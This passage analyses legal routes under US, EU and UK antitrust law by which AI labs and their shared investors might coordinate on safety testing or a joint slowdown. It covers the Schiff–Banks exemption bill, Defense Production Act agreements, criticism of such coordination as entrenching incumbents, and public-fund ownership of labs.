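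| Route | Who must act | Could it include a limit on speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The labs notify the agencies | Not as the Act stands |
| Private standards | A standards organization | Tests are safer than limits |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | Only if the department accepts it, and plaintiffs could still sue |
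| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The president's delegate and the attorney general | Possibly |
| Joint petition | The labs or their investors | They may ask for a limit but not impose one |
| Exemption from antitrust law | Congress | Yes |
| EU Article 101(3) | The labs judge their own agreement | Possibly, but hard to defend |
| UK public-policy exclusion | A government minister | Yes, under UK law only |

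### Research ventures and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects companies that sign a contract to do research together. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. If the companies have notified the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of triple damages.

Joint safety tests would probably qualify under the Act. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The Act could help them test models before release. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, and most agreements that limit their other research, so it would not protect a joint pause.

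Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a set time and follow a transparent, reviewable process. This would let labs pause after an alarming discovery, but it would not cover an agreement to develop AI more slowly throughout the takeoff period, which reduces the risk most in Gan's model.

Congress extended the Act in 2004 to organizations that write standards through open procedures, but not to the companies that take part. A lab that helped write a standard could therefore still face triple damages. Standards could make labs test more or spend more on safety, but judging by Gan's model, this isn't a good substitute for going slower. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk of catastrophe in the model's main scenario would fall from 75% to about 54%.

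### Asking the agencies first

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favorable letter states only the department's present intention, so the department can still sue later, and customers and states can sue anyway. Felstead suggests that labs had not asked for a letter because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain and afraid of an investigation. Just Security adds that the process often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency.

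The agencies could also publish general guidance. Their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors created a "safety zone" for joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it, but they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead wants new guidelines with a safe harbor for AI safety research, but concedes that the old tests would not help leading labs. A joint pause works best if every leading lab joins, which would leave fewer than three comparable competitors outside it.

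In April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned companies about illegal information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September, Stanley Woodward had become head of the antitrust division. He said existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and that any leading lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was considering new guidance.

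Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement by the agencies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a good model for sharing reports of incidents and security flaws, but not for discussing release dates, spending on training or the pace of development. New guidance might therefore protect the conversations that labs can already defend most easily, and leave discussions of pace as legally risky as before.

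The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business lobby's question in November opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance. One objected that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety, and cited the *Professional Engineers* case. Another preferred regulating AI developers directly.

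### Agreements that the government sponsors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president, or an official acting for him, invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement for national defense. The official must first find that there is a threat to national defense or preparedness. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must then find that no agreement that harmed competition less could reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this route in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

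The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement about AI systems that can attack power grids might qualify. Such an agreement could perhaps limit training. But officials have mostly used the Act to increase production, and an agreement to produce less would probably face a challenge. Felstead mentions section 708 of the Act only as a subject for future work.

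The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026, is much looser. Its signatories promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally" binding. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and its audits don't change the incentive to race in Gan's model.

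The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026). A president's approval does not make such meetings immune from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their plan to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court said that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorized.

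The companies could fairly safely discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities. But if they compared training schedules, a plaintiff could use the meetings as evidence of an agreement. Nvidia owns shares in the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic and signed the Accord alongside them, so all three will be at the meetings. Google, whose parent owns part of Anthropic, will be there too.

### Asking jointly for a law

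Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would hurt other competitors. The Supreme Court established this in *Noerr* (1961), a case about railroads that campaigned for laws against truckers. The protection covers investors as well as labs, provided they are genuinely trying to persuade the government. OpenAI, Anthropic and their shared owners could therefore jointly ask Congress to cap the computing power that any lab may use for training.

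Rival labs could not legally start a joint pause to put pressure on Congress. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal even though the lawyers were seeking legislation, which the city passed.

OpenAI supports a federal AI framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and is open to a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The Senate proposal would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing.

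A law that labs support may be no stricter than the rules it replaces. ArcaMax reports that the framework bill Trahan backs would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The bill would also extend a 2015 law that lets companies share cyber threat information without antitrust liability.

### An exemption from Congress

Felstead favors an exemption modeled on that 2015 law, and praises a draft from the Law Reform Institute that would let labs share information and help one another to prevent serious harm from AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would also protect agreements for "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI.

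The bill's list of dangers that could justify an agreement includes theft of AI by hostile countries, help with building biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such risks. Before the labs begin a joint delay, they must send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the specific danger and the scope of the restriction, but they do not have to wait for approval.

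If a customer later sues, the labs must prove they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the danger, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the overall danger, which might include a pause that lets a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

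A shared owner could make the purpose test harder to pass. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic delay their next models by three months because both models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a fund with shares in both labs had urged the delay partly to protect subscription revenue, its emails could help a customer argue that the labs had a second purpose. The fund might also qualify for the exemption, since the bill covers private entities and not only AI developers, but it would have to pass the same test.

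The bill has some gaps. Its protection for sharing information explicitly does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but the bill does not repeat this limit for agreements to delay. It sets no maximum length for a pause. It also keeps the labs' notices secret, so customers waiting for a new model might not know that a joint delay was the reason.

Bob Latta, a Republican congressman, had proposed similar language for the annual defense bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would protect the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, and would require notice to the FTC as well. It would withhold protection if either agency decided the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Labs would be less certain of protection under Latta's version, but customers would be safer from abuse.

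*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that the defense bill included the Schiff–Banks proposal. Neither report shows that the exemption has become law.

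### European and British routes

US permission would not protect labs from EU or UK law. In the EU, companies judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3), and they must prove that it does if someone challenges it. In 1999, the European Commission accepted an agreement among washing-machine makers to phase out their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity.

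Labs could compare a dangerous model to a wasteful washing machine, but the manufacturers replaced wasteful machines with better ones, whereas labs that paused would leave customers waiting. The labs would also have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as limiting who could use the model, would not work.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors contain a safe harbor for sustainability standards, and sustainability can include social aims such as human rights. The standard must be open and voluntary, and companies must remain free to exceed it. If the participating companies have more than 20% of the market, the standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. A testing standard for AI might qualify if the Commission counted AI safety as sustainability. A limit on capability would probably not qualify, because it would keep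 better models from customers.

Under the guidelines, benefits to society as a whole count only if the customers an agreement harms substantially overlap with the people who benefit. This overlap is hard to show for many environmental agreements. It would be easier to show for a measure that prevented a global AI catastrophe, because every customer would be among the people it protected. The labs would still have to convince the Commission that the danger was real.

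Britain's competition authority, the CMA, is more lenient towards agreements that fight climate change than towards other agreements. Under its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, it counts their benefits to all UK consumers. Companies can also discuss a planned agreement with the CMA, and if the CMA raises no concerns, it will not fine them for carrying out the plan. The guidance does not cover AI, but the CMA could write similar guidance that does.

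UK ministers can also exclude an agreement from the ban on anticompetitive agreements for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did so in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. A minister could use the same power to let AI labs agree to pause training.

### The charge of entrenchment

Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*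 reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share the worry.

Coordination could protect the leading labs from competition even if they sincerely feared a catastrophe. Suppose they agreed on safety checks that cost $200 million per model. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily pay for them, but a start-up that had raised $300 million could not afford to compete. A joint pause would also let the leaders keep earning money from their existing models without worrying that another lab in the pause would make those models obsolete.

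Rules about open models, which anyone can download and modify, raise the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about the risks of powerful open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that labs with closed models would benefit if regulators examined open ones more closely. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say this could amount to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

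Critics can also cite Gan's model, in which no lab could get ahead if every lab immediately published what it learned about building more capable AI, so all of them would slow to the joint pace. Real open models fall well short of this, because labs publish late, keep some research private and also help foreign rivals. But a rule that discouraged openness could still make being first more valuable, and so speed up the race.

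Two former antitrust officials think no exemption is necessary. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that existing laws cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that AI firms do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law does not forbid legitimate safety work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI needed no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

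This is enough for labs that want to share warnings about security flaws, but it does not address the argument for pacing, that a lab acting alone loses ground to its rivals and removes only part of the danger. Anyone who accepts that argument needs either a law that sets the pace or some form of permission for labs to coordinate. A law would let elected officials decide how to treat small companies and open models, whereas an exemption such as the Schiff–Banks bill would leave much of that decision to the leading labs.

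### What shared owners could add

The best route for shared owners is to support a law that binds every lab. Antitrust law protects genuine joint petitions to the government, and the owners would not have to favor one lab over another. They might also be more willing than other investors to accept a limit, because someone invested only in the leading lab could lose that lab's advantage. But critics would point out that shared owners also profit when incumbents face fewer challengers. The owners would be more credible if they supported exemptions for small developers, or limits that expired unless Congress renewed them.

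Investors could fund outside standards at little cost. If each of the 95 or more investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic gave $1 million a year to independent testers, they would raise at least $95 million a year. An investor in both labs has more reason to give than an investor in one, because a good test benefits both of its holdings. The investors should fund the testers without choosing the experts or voting on the standard, to avoid the problem in *Allied Tube*, where manufacturers packed a meeting to block a rival product.

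Shared owners could also vote for labs to publish their safety tests, but few have enough votes to affect the outcome. Those who pressed for disclosure might find it harder to claim the investment-only exemption.

An investment fund could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before putting the same safety questions to several labs. A favorable letter would not prevent a private lawsuit, but it would show other funds which questions the department considered harmless. Investors could also fund a research venture on condition that the labs notify the agencies and publish the results.

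Shared owners can contribute little to the other routes. Under section 708, the government decides whom to invite and what the agreement may cover. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, a prominent role for investors could make it harder for the labs to prove that safety was their only purpose.

### A public fund with a stake in every lab

A public fund might seem a better shared owner because a government can care about people who own no shares. The fund's legal protection would depend on which government owned it.

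US antitrust law does not apply to the federal government. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff could not sue the Postal Service under antitrust law because it was part of the government. A fund inside a federal agency would probably have the same protection. If Congress set the fund up as a separate company, its protection would depend on the wording of the law. The labs would have no immunity, so customers could still sue them if they agreed with one another to slow down at the fund's request.

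US states are immune from federal antitrust law when they act as sovereigns, under *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California program that limited raisin sales. A state law restricting AI training would probably qualify. A state pension fund that lobbied labs as a shareholder might not, because it would be acting much like any other investor. Private companies can share a state's immunity only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises them.

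Foreign governments usually lose their immunity in US courts when they do business as private investors do. MGX of Abu Dhabi and Singapore's GIC buy shares in AI labs as venture funds do, so they would probably have to defend an antitrust case on its merits. EU competition law also applies to state-owned bodies when they engage in economic activity.

A government that can pass laws can slow a race without buying shares. Suppose a public fund held 10% of each of three labs, each lab's founder owned 13% of that lab and none of the others, and all other holdings were tiny. If control equaled ownership, each lab would put a weight λ of about 0.37 on its rivals' profits. In Gan's main scenario, this would lower the racing hurdle from 8.25% a month to about 3.1%. A law that set the joint pace for every lab would have the same effect as lowering the hurdle to 0.25%, without spending public money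 on shares, and would also bind labs that refused to sell shares to the government.

Owning shares in AI labs could give a government information about them and a portion of their profits, which it could spend on people whom AI harms. But a government that depended on those profits might become less willing to regulate the labs. A government might also give up most of its influence when it buys the shares. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

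Government-owned shares are most useful where a government wants to slow the race but cannot do so by law. For example, a foreign government's fund could vote its shares in a US lab even though that country's parliament could not regulate the lab's training in the United States. The US government has less need for shares. President Trump prefers light regulation, and an administration that did not want a legal limit on speed would be unlikely to use its shareholder votes to impose one.
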